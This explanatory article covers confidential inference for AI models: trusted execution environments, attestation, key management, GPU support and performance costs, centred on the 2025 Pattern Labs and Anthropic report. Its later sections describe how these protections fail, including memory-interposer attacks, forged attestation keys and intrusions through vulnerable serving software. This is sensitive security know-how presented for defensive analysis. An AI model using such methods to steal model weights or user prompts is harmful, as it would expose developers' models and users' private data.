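# Confidential inference systems: protecting AI model weights and user data while a model runs

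## What confidential inference is and what the 2025 report set out to do

Confidential inference is a way of running an AI model so that the company operating the machines can't read the model or the data users send to it. Inference means using a trained model to produce answers. Confidential inference depends on processors that can isolate part of their memory from the rest of the machine and prove to an outsider which program is running inside. In June 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and a security company then named Pattern Labs published a design for such a system. Their report, *Confidential Inference Systems*, describes the system's parts and the ways it could fail.

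The design addresses a gap in ordinary encryption. Disk encryption protects a file in storage, and TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, protects it as it crosses a network. Neither protects data while a program is using it. The *Confidential Computing Primer*, which the AI developer Cohere wrote for customers of its confidential hosting service, explains that a running program normally keeps its data unencrypted in memory, where the operating system and anyone with privileged access to the machine can read it.

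Each layer of a language model takes a list of numbers, x, that represents the user's text and multiplies it by a large table of learned numbers, W, which holds some of the model's weights. The following steps use the product, Wx. The chip needs the actual values of x and W to do this multiplication, so whoever controls its memory can copy both.

### The three parties

Suppose a hospital wants a model to summarize patient records. An AI developer trained the model and runs it on machines rented from a cloud company. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the hospital the data owner, the developer the model owner and the cloud company the service provider. The service provider may rent out bare machines on which the developer builds its own service, or sell ready-made access to the model, as Amazon does with Bedrock.

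The hospital wants to hide the records and summaries from the developer and the cloud company. The developer wants to hide the model's weights and architecture (the order and layout of its calculations) from the hospital and the cloud company. The cloud company has no secrets of its own to protect, but it wants to show the others that it cannot see theirs, because that will win it customers among hospitals and developers.

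Cohere's *Security Model* describes the infrastructure provider, such as a cloud company, as a highly privileged party that can read anything in the host's memory unless confidential computing prevents it. An intruder who takes over the cloud company's systems, or an employee who abuses them, can do the same. User data is also exposed when the developer owns its data center, because the developer is then both model owner and service provider. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on an open-source confidential inference system, points out that a provider that controls both hardware and software can read every prompt.

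A stolen batch of records harms the patients in it. A thief who copies the weights has the whole model and can run it without restrictions or monitoring, paying only to run it and not to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and an estimated running cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

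### The building blocks

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a machine whose memory even the operating system cannot read. The processor encrypts that memory with keys that never leave the chip, so an administrator who copies it gets only scrambled data. The hardware also disables debugging tools inside the TEE, because they could otherwise pause a program and inspect its variables.

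A TEE can hold a single program or a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer. One physical server usually runs several virtual machines under a supervising program called the hypervisor, which can normally read all their data. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP prevent the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's data, and a virtual machine protected this way is called a confidential virtual machine. Models do most of their arithmetic on a separate chip, a GPU or similar accelerator, so that chip needs protection too.

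Isolation alone would not be enough for the hospital, because the cloud company could set up an isolated program that copies every record to disk. The hospital also needs to know which program is inside the TEE, and it learns this through measurement and attestation. A measurement is a hash of the software loaded into the TEE, a short string that changes if anyone alters the code. An attestation is a statement that reports the measurements to someone outside, signed with a key that only the genuine hardware holds. If the measurement in the signed statement matches the one the hospital expects, the hospital knows which program will receive its records. To establish that this program handles the records safely, someone must also read the source code and check that it produces the software with that measurement.

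The developer has a similar problem with the weights, which stay encrypted in the cloud company's storage until the TEE needs them. A key management system (KMS) can hold the decryption key, and it uses or releases keys only under policies that its owner sets. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe it, a person or program then needs permission under the policy to decrypt the model, rather than knowledge of the key. The developer can write a policy that grants permission only to a TEE with the right attestation.

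In practice, the KMS does not handle the weights themselves, which can run to terabytes for a frontier model. The developer uses envelope encryption, in which a data encryption key encrypts the weights and a key encryption key encrypts the data key. The developer can then store the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key on machines it does not trust, while the key encryption key stays in the KMS. To decrypt the weights, the TEE sends the encrypted data key to the KMS, which returns it in a form that only the TEE can use. This protection depends on the KMS policy, because anyone who can edit that policy can in effect read the weights.

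### Why the design does not compute on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption can close the gap without trusted hardware. The hospital would encrypt its records and keep the only key. The server would compute on the encrypted records and send back an encrypted summary that only the hospital could decrypt. Pattern Labs and Anthropic dismiss the technique in a footnote as not yet mature enough for the scale and performance that AI inference requires.

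Progress since then has been fast, though from a very low base. Themis, an open-source system from Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), took 366 seconds to run a 128-token input through Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, on one NVIDIA H100 accelerator. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) brought the time to generate each new token with the same model to just under 100 seconds. At that rate, a 500-token summary of a patient's record would take nearly 14 hours.

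Both groups use an encryption scheme, CKKS, that supports little beyond adding numbers, multiplying them and shifting their positions. They must therefore replace the model's other functions, such as exponentials and inverse square roots, with polynomials that approximate them. Encrypted numbers can also go through only a limited number of successive multiplications before the server must run a computationally heavy refresh.

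On November 30, 2026, the startup Belfort released Bel-0, which runs Llama 3.1 8B, a similar model, under homomorphic encryption at about two tokens per second on eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 accelerators. At that speed, the 500-token summary would take about four minutes. Belfort's chief executive writes in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026) that the system is still much slower than the same model without encryption, and that people should use it only with test data. The 2025 footnote looks a little dated for small models but still holds for large ones. Llama 3.1 8B has eight billion parameters, while Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models at between hundreds of billions and a few trillion.

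Another obstacle, besides speed, is that both systems leave the model's weights unencrypted on the server. Fan and colleagues make no attempt to protect the weights, while Yu and colleagues hide them only from the client. That approach works if the developer owns the server, but in the hospital example the server belongs to the cloud company, which could copy the model. Homomorphic encryption, as used in these systems, would therefore protect the hospital's data but not the developer's weights.

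### Two separate aims

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide TEE-based systems in the same way, into a confidential data aspect, which covers the model's inputs and outputs, and a confidential model aspect, which covers its weights and architecture. A system can implement either or both, and each aspect needs its own design because the data and the weights travel by different routes.

A service can keep the model confidential while exposing the hospital's records. The developer encrypts the weights so that only the TEE can decrypt them, but the hospital's TLS connection ends at an ordinary server of the cloud company, which decrypts the records and forwards them to the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic include this arrangement among their design options and note that it does not implement the data aspect. A hospital could easily miss the difference, since it sees an encrypted connection to a service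 that does run in a TEE.

It is just as easy to build a system that protects the data but not the weights. For example, the hospital could encrypt its records so that only the TEE can read them, while the developer leaves an unencrypted copy of the weights in cloud storage. This does no harm if the model is already public. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), which Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite as an example of the data aspect, describes a Stanford prototype that connects a user's own device to a model running on a confidential H100. The prototype used Qwen-32B, whose weights anyone can download.

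Pattern Labs and Anthropic set somewhat stricter requirements for protecting model weights than for protecting user data. The model owner must be able to confirm which program receives the weights and to audit where they go. For the data owner, the same checks are "optional." Without them, the hospital's records may well stay private, but the hospital has to trust the developer to keep them private. The paper's stated goal is for the data owner to keep its data confidential "without needing to trust the other two parties," and only a system that includes the optional checks meets it.

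Protecting user data would let the hospital send records outside its own network. This protection also covers material that the model retrieves from storage or caches between requests. Protecting the weights would let the developer install its model in the hospital's server room without giving the hospital a copy. As a reason to pursue both aims together, the LessWrong post *private ai clouds are the future of inference* argues that if the weights are readable only inside the boundary that protects user queries, a thief who wants the model has to break the same protections that keep the queries private.

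### Where the report came from

The paper is labeled "Version 1.0, June 2025." Anthropic announced it on June 18 under a different title, *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, which the LessWrong post also uses. That title fits one variant in the paper, in which a whole virtual machine serves as the TEE, but the paper also covers narrower variants. Pattern Labs had changed its name to Irregular by September 2025, when it announced $80 million in funding (Irregular, 2025).

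The idea of using TEEs to protect weights from theft was not new in 2025. RAND's report of the previous year, which drew on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, among others, defined five security levels for model weights, each by the attackers it should stop. The top two matter here:

- Security Level 4 (SL4) means a system that can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions. RAND has in mind many of the leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, and the kind of operation that the top cyber nations can carry out more than 100 times a year.
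- Security Level 5 (SL5) means a system that could plausibly thwart most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states, the handful on which such a state concentrates its resources. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach this level.

RAND's experts disagreed about much of what SL4 and SL5 require, but they overwhelmingly agreed about confidential computing, the general term for running workloads in TEEs. They saw it as a strategic next step for protecting weights, feasible in the near term but not ready for production in mid-2024. RAND said little about how to build an inference service on confidential computing. Irregular presents the 2025 paper as going beyond the "brief directions" in RAND's report.

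Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, worked on both documents. He co-wrote the RAND report while at Pattern Labs. So when Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite RAND in favor of confidential computing, they are partly citing Lahav's own work, although the recommendation also draws on the 32 interviews and so reflects more than one company's view.

### What the report leaves out

Pattern Labs and Anthropic offer principles and a reference design. They report no working system, speed measurements or experiments, and they state that their list of threats is not a comprehensive security review. *OpenPcc* criticizes the paper for giving a high-level overview without a deployable implementation, and says Anthropic has published neither source code nor finished software to go with it. That description is accurate, so an outsider can judge the paper's reasoning but cannot check whether any Anthropic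 service follows it.

The paper also covers the model only while it answers requests. It leaves aside training, fine-tuning and research on the model's internals, although confidential computing could apply to all of them. It treats the accelerator as a single device attached to a host and does not address the security of links between accelerators. This omission matters for the largest models, which run across many accelerators at once. The weights also exist outside the inference server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an insecure backup, which could undo the model's confidentiality however well the TEE works. RAND had similarly pointed out a year earlier that a thief can take a less secure copy of the weights if one exists anywhere.

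## How the proposed system works

In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, a TEE runs on the cloud company's server alongside ordinary programs. These programs start the TEE. They also carry all its messages, because its only connection is a single channel to its host. The design assumes that an attacker may control everything outside the TEE, including these programs, the network and the storage. Such an attacker can block or delay messages but should see only encrypted weights and prompts.

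### From stored weights to an answer

Before the service starts, the developer encrypts the model's weights and architecture and places them in ordinary cloud storage. The host then starts a TEE that contains a loader, a generic program that can fetch, decrypt and run many different models. The loader holds none of the developer's secrets, because its own code is unencrypted and anyone with a copy could reverse-engineer it. It therefore has to ask the KMS for help before it can read the weights:

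1. The loader creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. The private key stays in the TEE.
2. The hardware signs an attestation that contains the loader's measurement and the new public key. The loader sends this to the KMS with the encrypted data key.
3. The KMS checks the signature and compares the measurement with the developer's policy.
4. If both are right, the KMS decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the TEE's public key and sends it back.
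5. The loader recovers the data key with its private key and decrypts the weights.

The host relays all of these messages and could try to substitute its own public key, so that the KMS would encrypt the data key for the host. But the hardware's signature covers the public key, so the swap would invalidate the attestation. Replaying an old attestation would not help either, because the host never had the matching private key.

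The hospital's software can make a similar check before it sends any records. It asks the TEE for an attestation, verifies it, and encrypts the records so that only the holder of the matching private key can read them. Alternatively, it can encrypt the records through a KMS whose policy lets only the approved TEE decrypt them. The summary comes back encrypted in the same way. If the connection ends at the cloud company's ordinary server rather than inside the TEE, the company can read the records there, so encrypting them again on their way into the TEE would not hide them from the company.

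In Hazy Research's prototype, the client checked attestations from both the CPU and the GPU, which added two to six seconds at the start of each chat. Encrypting and decrypting the messages took only milliseconds. The client and the TEE also agreed on fresh keys for every session, so a thief who later stole a long-term key could not decrypt old chats. But the demonstration ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, inside a virtual machine with closed-source code, so its users still had to trust Azure.

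### Where to keep the key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the KMS. The most convenient is the cloud company's own key service, which may already be able to check attestations. However, the cloud company could then access the key, as could anyone who takes over the developer's administrator account. In the paper's example on Amazon's cloud, an intruder finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, edits the key's policy to grant themselves access, and decrypts the model.

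The developer can instead run a KMS on its own machine, perhaps in another company's cloud. If the machine is in the developer's building, the cloud company that serves the model has no access to the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that this option eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy, but that seems too strong, because an intruder or employee who controls the developer's machine could edit the policy. The developer also has to secure the connection and write the code that checks attestations, and a mistake in that code could release the key to a fake TEE.

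The remaining option is to run the KMS inside the TEE, which RAND's top two security levels effectively require. The TEE generates the key and never releases it, so an attacker would have to break the TEE or find a flaw in its code. But some TEEs have no permanent memory of their own, so the key disappears when they shut down, and one TEE would have to stay on all the time to preserve it. To keep the weights from its own staff, the developer would also have to destroy the unencrypted copy left from training or train the model inside a TEE.

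Wherever the KMS is, Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise the developer to log every decryption. For especially dangerous models, they suggest keeping the KMS offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

### Encrypting a trillion weights

Frontier models are large enough to run into a limit of AES-GCM, a standard encryption method that Pattern Labs and Anthropic name among those such systems use. AES-GCM generates a stream of random-looking 16-byte blocks from the key and a counter, and combines each block with 16 bytes of data. The counter has 32 bits, and two of its values are unavailable for data. One message can therefore hold at most

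(2³² − 2) × 16 = 2³⁶ − 32 bytes,

or about 64 GiB (68.7 billion bytes). This agrees with the limit in the US standard for the method, Dworkin's *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (2007), which gives it as 2³⁹ − 256 bits. An internet standard based on it was off by one byte, as Smith (2017) reported in *RFC Errata*. If the counter ran past its limit, the stream would repeat, and an attacker could combine two encrypted blocks to cancel it out and learn how the underlying weights differ.

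A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up 10¹² bytes, which is about 14.6 times the limit. The developer must therefore split it into at least 15 messages, each with its own starting value for the counter. The loader must also check that the host has not dropped or reordered any messages.

A separate limit of about 2³² messages applies to each key when the starting values are random. AWS's own key service avoids this limit by deriving a new key for each encryption. Fifteen messages are far below the limit, but a developer would probably split the model into much smaller pieces, because the loader should verify each piece before using it. With pieces of one mebibyte (2²⁰ bytes), the model needs about 954,000 messages, and a single key would reach the limit after roughly 4,500 encryptions of the whole model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn against reusing keys for this reason, and using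 a new data key for each encryption solves the problem.

### Extending the protection to accelerators

The loader starts on a CPU, so the weights and records have to travel from there to the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two approaches, one for accelerators that can act as TEEs themselves and another for those that can't.

An accelerator with native support decrypts the data internally and produces its own attestation. In the strictest version, only the accelerator ever holds the keys, and the host forwards data it cannot read. The CPU then needs no TEE, but the accelerator has to do all the processing, including work the CPU normally does, such as splitting text into tokens. Vaswani, Volos and colleagues designed hardware extensions that create TEEs in Graphcore's accelerators (*Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator*, 2023).

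NVIDIA's chips use a version with two TEEs. A confidential virtual machine on the CPU decrypts the data and encrypts it again for the GPU. The weakness is that the user has to trust more components, including the CPU and the virtual machine's operating system. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory directly, so the driver places encrypted data in a "bounce buffer," a shared area of memory that the host can see. The GPU then copies the data and decrypts it. Both ends count the messages, so the host cannot resend an old one as new. The GPU also switches off its debugging port and performance counters.

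Sources disagree about whether NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs encrypt their own memory. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, write that they do, but did not test Blackwell. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, did test it and describe its memory as unencrypted. Both papers describe the memory as unencrypted in the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The host can't read the GPU's memory whether or not it is encrypted, so encryption matters mainly against an attacker who can physically probe the chip.

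If the accelerator has no such features, the CPU's TEE can be extended to cover it. Google's TPUs still lacked these features in late 2025, according to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a newsletter post by elsiejang1. One way to extend the TEE is for the CPU or hypervisor to block every other program from reaching the accelerator. If the hypervisor does the blocking, users have to trust whoever controls it. Amazon's Nitro system likewise requires trust in Amazon, according to Mishra (2026) in *Running AI Agents Inside TEEs Without Losing Your Mind*. A simpler option is to treat a whole virtual machine as the TEE and attach the accelerator to it, but a flaw in the operating system or any of its services could then expose the data. In both versions the data crosses from the CPU to the accelerator unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that the approach "is not airtight."

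### Links between accelerators

The 2025 paper does not cover the links between accelerators. These links carry partial results several times for each token, and those results contain information about the user's text. NVIDIA connects its GPUs through a fast link called NVLink, whose protection depends on the hardware generation.

On Hopper, encrypting NVLink traffic would mean sending all of it through the GPU's copy engine, which slows some workloads. NVIDIA therefore offers a mode that treats NVLink as trusted and leaves the data on it unencrypted. The mode assigns eight GPUs and four switches to one confidential virtual machine, and the attestation covers both the GPUs and the switches. Someone with physical access could still tap the link. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms this but notes that equipment to decode NVLink may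 be hard to obtain because NVLink is proprietary.

Blackwell GPUs have dedicated hardware that encrypts NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that this encryption reduced bandwidth between B200 GPUs by 11 to 18 percent. The switches can no longer read the data, which improves security but prevents them from adding up partial results for the GPUs.

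Eight B200s together have about 1.46 trillion bytes of usable memory. The model in the encryption example would fit, with room left for users' data, but a model with several trillion one-byte weights would need more than one server. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network, so data for another server has to take a slower route through both CPUs. NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, is meant to extend the protection. VentureBeat describes the 72-GPU Rubin rack as encrypting every connection.

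### Checking the code

The loader must be able to decrypt both the weights and the records, so a hidden instruction could send either to an outsider. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want all parties to be able to inspect the loader's source code.

The paper suggests two arrangements for the code. With shared source, the developer and the cloud company jointly own the code and can both read it, while the hospital has to rely on the cloud company to protect its interests. With open source, the hospital can read the code itself or hire someone to do so. Only open source fits the paper's goal that the data owner, here the hospital, should not need to trust the developer or the cloud company.

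Reading the source is not enough if one party compiles the program. The developer could publish harmless code and then build a version that copies the hospital's records. There are three ways to rule this out:

- **Reproducible builds.** Anyone who compiles the published source gets exactly the same file, and therefore the same measurement. Every step has to be reproducible, from compiling the program to packaging it for the TEE. A timestamp in one file would be enough to change the result.
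- **Binary analysis.** An expert uses a tool such as BinDiff to compare the finished program with its source. This works without a reproducible build but leaves more to the expert's judgment.
- **A program from an outside group.** The parties use a version that someone else has built and checked, for example an open-source project. They then need good reason to trust those checks.

The tools that build the program need the same care. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 security talk showing that one build process for TEEs downloaded its tools over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them. They also recommend starting from an empty system image and adding only the libraries the loader needs.

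That advice is hard to follow when running a language model, which normally depends on a GPU driver, a large machine-learning library and serving software. A confidential virtual machine adds a whole operating system. Chrapek and colleagues found this kind of TEE much easier to work with than Intel's older SGX, which isolates a single program, but it leaves far more code to audit.

The loader receives the model's architecture as encrypted data, so the hospital can't inspect it. The loader therefore has to limit what an architecture file can make it do. Otherwise, a developer could hide instructions in the file that leak the records.

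### The cost in speed

The GPU does its arithmetic at almost full speed in confidential mode, because it works on unencrypted numbers. Most of the delay comes from communication. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a company called Confidential.ai, measured how long the CPU took to send one command to a B200 GPU. The time rose from 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds, or about 12 microseconds per command. With vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, the CPU sent about 185 commands for each step of a small model. The extra time per step was

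185 × 12.3 microseconds ≈ 2.3 milliseconds.

A step that normally took 4.5 milliseconds therefore took 6.8, and the system produced a third fewer tokens per second with eight requests running at once.

Software can avoid much of this. The GPU can record a sequence of commands and replay it when the CPU sends a single instruction. In a simplified test by Asad and Grunseid, recording the whole step cut the slowdown from 141 percent to 4 percent. Confidential mode also makes the CPU wait each time it copies a finished token back from the GPU. Newer versions of some serving programs do this copying in a separate thread, so the CPU can prepare the next step during the copy.

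Published test results differ widely, largely because some tests used such changes and others did not. Chrapek and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, tested an H100 in September 2025. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports a later test run for Mozilla's Anonym. Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which sells confidential AI hosting. NVIDIA published its own results in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* (2026). SGLang, in the table below, is another serving program.

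| Test | Hardware | Model and load | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Llama 2 7B on vLLM, various batch and input sizes | 4.4–7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 17.5% |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s | Kimi K2.6 on standard vLLM, one short request at a time | 48% |
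| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s | Kimi K2.6 on standard vLLM, 32 long requests at once | 30% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B on standard SGLang, 16–64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 on modified SGLang, 32 requests at once | about 3% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B on modified SGLang, 4–256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% |

Wang and colleagues report losses of 17.7 and 21.1 percent, which differ from the table's figures because they divide the difference in speed by the slower, confidential speed. The table divides by the normal speed, as the other tests do. Users in their test also waited 22 to 28 percent longer for the first token. Wang and colleagues did not trace the causes, so it is unclear why their losses are two to four times those of Chrapek and colleagues on similar hardware.

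A larger model usually loses less because each step involves more arithmetic, so the fixed delays take up a smaller share of the time. On an H100, Hazy Research measured an average loss of 22 percent for a model with 3 billion weights and 0.3 percent for one with 32 billion. The Qwen model that Wang and colleagues tested has 30 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion for each token, which may explain why it lost more than its size would suggest. The loss also depends on the length of the answer. In Asad and Grunseid's test of MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, it was 14 percent for answers of 256 tokens and about 1 percent for answers of 2,048.

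The lowest figures for large models come from companies that sell confidential computing, and they depend on modified software. An operator who installs a standard version today could lose a third of its capacity. Hardware that encrypts data directly on the connection between CPU and GPU should bring further improvement by removing the bounce buffer. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that Blackwell GPUs support this, but the CPU and any switch between them must support it too.

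These software changes also make the code harder to check. Pattern Labs and Anthropic expected that a well-designed loader might not need frequent changes. But if the loader includes serving software that is still changing to recover lost speed, every update produces a new measurement. Someone then has to review the new code, and the developer has to approve it in the KMS policy and revoke approval for the old version.

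## Does the security argument hold?

In their threat model, Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume the attacker controls everything outside the TEE, and each of the three parties treats the other two as attackers. The hospital, for example, has to plan for a developer that tries to read its records. The design protects only the secrecy of the data and the integrity of the code, so an attacker who shuts the service down has not defeated it.

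### Systemic and introduced risks

Systemic risks come from the components that the system relies on. A flaw in the processor might let another program infer the TEE's data from a cache they share. An attacker might steal the private key that signs attestations and use it to sign false ones, or tamper with a server before it reaches the data center. The people who build an inference service can't repair a processor, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic mostly advise them to watch for newly disclosed flaws and install patches quickly. For SL5, they repeat RAND's recommendation to have a team of experts search the components for unknown flaws.

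Introduced risks come from the builders' mistakes and can exist even if every component works as promised. If the builders leave debug mode available in the TEE, an attacker can watch the program while it handles the weights. A bug in how the loader reads incoming data might let an attacker run code inside the TEE. The remedies are security reviews and red teams, people hired to attack the system.

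Pattern Labs and Anthropic count a flaw in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, as an introduced risk because the builders chose to put PyTorch inside the TEE, even though they did not write it.

### The argument in four premises

The paper never sets out its security argument in one place, but it comes down to four premises:

1. The hardware keeps the TEE's memory unreadable to everyone outside it.
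2. Nobody can forge an attestation.
3. The attested code does not leak the weights or the records.
4. The weights and records reach only attested code in readable form.

If all four are true, the secrets can be read only inside a program that does not leak them, on hardware that nobody can look into. If one is false, the other three may not help. The hospital can hire someone to check the third and fourth by reading code and settings. It largely has to rely on the chip makers for the first two.

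### Reading the memory

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a company called van Schaik showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat the first premise cheaply. *TEE.fail* describes their interposer, a device that sits between a processor and its memory and lets an attacker record the data passing between them. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Theirs cost less than $1,000, using parts from secondhand marketplaces, and worked on DDR5, the memory in current servers. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which is already part of the threat model.

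The recorded data is encrypted, but Intel's server chips always encrypt the same value at the same memory address to the same result. Suppose a program writes each patient's test result, positive or negative, to the same address in turn. An observer would see only two encrypted values, and if they knew one patient's result, they could work out all the others without decrypting anything. Chuang and colleagues used this kind of repetition to recover cryptographic keys.

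Intel's earlier SGX chips for personal computers did not have this weakness, but they could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, far too little to serve a large model. Intel changed the encryption so that its server chips could protect up to a terabyte. Chuang and colleagues write that combining the larger capacity with the older guarantees needs further research.

AMD's newest server chips were vulnerable too. After earlier software attacks, AMD added a feature that hides a confidential virtual machine's encrypted memory from the hypervisor. The feature does not protect against a device attached to the memory itself, and the researchers recovered signing keys from a cryptographic library running inside a confidential virtual machine.

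The chip makers reply that their products were never meant to stop such attacks. In *TEE.fail* (2025), a security notice that shares the attack's name, Intel states that it still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope. Intel had said the same of WireTap and Battering RAM, two earlier interposer attacks on older memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, AMD takes the same position, and Intel has indicated that no microcode update (a change to a processor's built-in low-level code) can fix the encryption in current chips.

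The problem was still open in September 2026. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes an attack in which someone who controls the server uses a DDR5 interposer to replay old encrypted data to a TEE, which may then act on data it had already replaced. Chuang and colleagues had pointed out a year earlier that server chips no longer guard against replay.

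### Forging attestations

Physical access to one server can undermine trust in many others. On Intel's chips, SGX and TDX attestations both depend on a key held by a single Intel-signed program on each machine. Chuang and colleagues extracted this key from a server whose attestation status was up to date, and could then sign attestations for software that was not running in a TEE. They also passed NVIDIA's check while running GPU workloads without TEE protection, by presenting an attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own.

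For the developer, a forged attestation would defeat the exchange in which the KMS releases the data key. The attacker could put the approved loader's measurement and their own public key in the attestation, and the KMS would then encrypt the data key for the attacker. If the KMS accepts any genuine Intel processor, the attacker could sign the forgery with a key taken from a server at home, without entering the cloud company's data center.

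Phala, a company that hosts AI models in TEEs, recognized this danger after WireTap. It wrote that "once SGX attestation keys are extracted, trust collapses," and announced a move from SGX to TDX and NVIDIA's confidential computing. Its chief technology officer said WireTap had not affected Phala. TEE.fail then extracted the corresponding key on a TDX machine and used it to break TDX's guarantees for applications built on dstack, Phala's toolkit for running software in TDX.

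The main defense so far is to accept attestations only from processors in known places. Chuang and colleagues report that some services began to adopt such checks after the disclosure. In the strictest version, the user gives secrets only to a list of individual processors in secure buildings. A developer could write such a list into its KMS policy, which would stop the attacker with a server at home but not the cloud company, whose processors are on the list.

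Pattern Labs and Anthropic do not promise that a TEE is unbreakable. They quote the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, whose aim is that breaking into a TEE should be "not an economically or logically viable attack." Judged by equipment price alone, the TEE.fail attack is easily viable, since the training cost that RAND cited for GPT-4 was at least 78,000 times the cost of the equipment. For an outsider, though, getting access is harder than buying the equipment. If the KMS accepts only listed processors, the thief has to get into a guarded building, attach a device to the right server and control its software without anyone noticing.

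The cloud company already controls the building and the server. It would risk its reputation and customers by attacking, and people disagree about how far its own employees could get unnoticed. The consortium's aim therefore looks achievable against outsiders, but much less so against the service provider, which the paper also counts as an attacker. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list physical attacks among the systemic risks and say that some systemic risks may be out of scope, without specifying which. The TEE.fail poster advises that users "must ensure they trust their cloud."

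### Flawed code inside the TEE

TEE.fail was a research demonstration. In November 2026, intruders got into commercial TEE services without touching the hardware.

NEAR AI sells access to open models that run in TEEs. Its *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes how an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the serving program, to run code on one inference server. On November 8 the intruder could have watched that server process users' requests, including those in confidential mode. From that server, the intruder reached systems outside the TEE and downloaded account details for about 100 users of a discontinued chat service. They also got into 18 AI agents on an older system that did not use a TEE, and took the agents' chat histories, settings and logs. NEAR AI found no indication that anyone had accessed the chat service's stored conversations or uploaded files.

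The company fixed SGLang on all its servers, replaced its credentials and contacted the affected users. It explained that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host, but not from a vulnerability in the software inside the TEE. This is correct, so the third premise can fail while the first two hold. Pattern Labs and Anthropic had identified this introduced risk, warning that any flaw in backend software running inside the TEE endangers the TEE. NEAR AI's models were open, so their weights were not secret. With a proprietary model, an intruder running code inside the TEE might also have been able to copy the decrypted weights.

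SGLang and NEAR AI's own setup both contributed to the intrusion. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, writes that NEAR AI had never set a password for SGLang's administrative functions, and that a bug in the company's proxy let an outside request reach them. Miller places the intrusion between November 6 and 8.

An outside company, teemoon, had noticed part of the problem months earlier. It makes an Android app for NEAR AI and had been reviewing the published software since July. It noted the missing password in August, and in September it noted that only the proxy protected those functions from outside access. It missed the bug in the proxy and the fact that one of the functions could run code. The source code was open to inspection by all parties, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic want, but the inspection depended mostly on volunteers. Miller knows of only one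 professional audit of the software behind these services, a 2025 review of dstack by zkSecurity, and of no bug bounty that covers the software.

Even after a fixed version is installed, the flawed one remains a risk if a KMS still approves it. Its measurement is still valid, so an attacker could start it again, exploit the known flaw and use the TEE's access to the KMS to decrypt the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" and advise builders to take special care to remove the old version's access.

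### Secrets that miss the TEE

The fourth premise fails if a prompt passes through an unprotected program on its way to the model. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos planted unique web links and credentials in about two million prompts and watched for anyone who used them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers had been stealing data from three AI hosting companies for months, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest theft, some stolen prompts came from requests the host had rejected before any model ran, so the attacker was probably copying traffic where it first arrived.

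OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many hosting companies, responded by dropping three of them. It also withdrew 125 endpoints from its "Zero Data Retention" option, under which hosts are not supposed to store prompts. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) does not name the three companies, but it links to an incident report from Phala, and Miller writes that Phala was apparently one of them.

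Phala runs all its models in TEEs, but according to Miller, the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, and proper use of the TEE should have stopped this theft. The attacker also needed a way in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which the TEE did not protect. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had earlier reported similar problems, in which Phala's customer traffic passed through software left in bypass mode. OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, most of the company's traffic, but sent nothing after November 11.

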